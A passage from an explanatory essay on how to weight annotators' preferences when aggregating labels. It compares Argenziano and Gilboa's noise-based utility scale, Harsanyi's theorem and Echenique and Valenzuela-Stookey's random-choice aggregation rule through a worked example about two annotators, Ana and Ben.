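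Argenziano and Gilboa also criticize Ng's premise because it implies that moving one cent from a person who can't detect the loss to a person who can detect the gain is an improvement. They think this amounts to deception. Ng replies that the same transfer is an improvement under their own sum of utilities if it does no other harm. He is right, so the objection applies equally to both theories. The social ranking of Ana and Ben's answers is a similar case, because Ben's loss from getting A instead of B falls just below the threshold.

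### Who chooses the weights

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) write in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* that preference intensity "can never be identified from choice data", so the planner or analyst has to choose the scale.

In their example, 90% of one group prefers option a to option b, and 70% of a second group of equal size prefers b to a. If everyone gains or loses 1 unit from a, the two groups' average utilities for a are 0.8 and −0.4, which add up to 0.4, so the planner should choose a. But if everyone in the second group cares three times as much, that group's average becomes −1.2, the total is −0.4, and the planner should choose b. People's choices are the same in both cases. The researchers add that a planner can always impose a scale, for example by making everyone's utilities run from −1 to 1, but can't then claim to maximize average utility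 in any meaningful sense.

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that a planner who respects unanimous preferences must maximize some weighted sum of people's utilities. It doesn't determine the weights, so it doesn't put annotators on a common scale. For Ana and Ben, any m from zero upwards is compatible with the theorem, and the winner depends on whether m is above or below 3.

The people in the two-group example have fixed preferences, so their choices contain no individual noise that could serve as a unit. Argenziano and Gilboa's argument requires such noise, and they are right that it provides a unit. However, the data can't show that a noticeable step matters as much to Ben as to Ana. That follows only from Consistency, which is a moral premise. Argenziano and Gilboa accept that one can say Ana's preference spans more steps than Ben's without concluding that society should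 side with her. The two papers therefore disagree more about whether this premise is acceptable than about what choices reveal. For annotators the premise looks weak, because much of their noise is unrelated to how they experience the outcome.

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey prefer to combine people's choices instead of their utilities. The probability that their planner picks an option is the weighted average of the individuals' probabilities of picking it. They prove that only this rule respects every agreement between people about how often to choose one option relative to another. They also report that, if every group has a positive weight, the rule achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best possible total utility, however intense anyone's preferences are.

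For Ana and Ben with equal weights, such a planner would choose A 52% of the time, B 15% and C 33%. If we set the utility of each person's worst answer to zero, C gives a total of 4, A gives 2, and this mixture gives about 2.8 on average. The mixture is a reasonable hedge when nobody knows who cares more, but it still favours Ana because the average includes Ben's mistakes as well as his preferences. If the planner knew each person's favourite and followed each half the time, it would choose A and C equally often and the average total would be 3.

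The weights in this rule are easier to interpret than weights on utilities. In the researchers' version for evaluating price changes, an analyst sets them by deciding how many people of one type would have to become better off to matter as much as one person of another type. A developer can decide this without measuring how strongly anyone prefers an outcome, and can explain the decision to the annotators. If the developer counts everyone equally, Ben gets no extra influence for caring more about the outcome, and Ana gets none for being more consistent, provided the developer has enough labels to know what each of them prefers.
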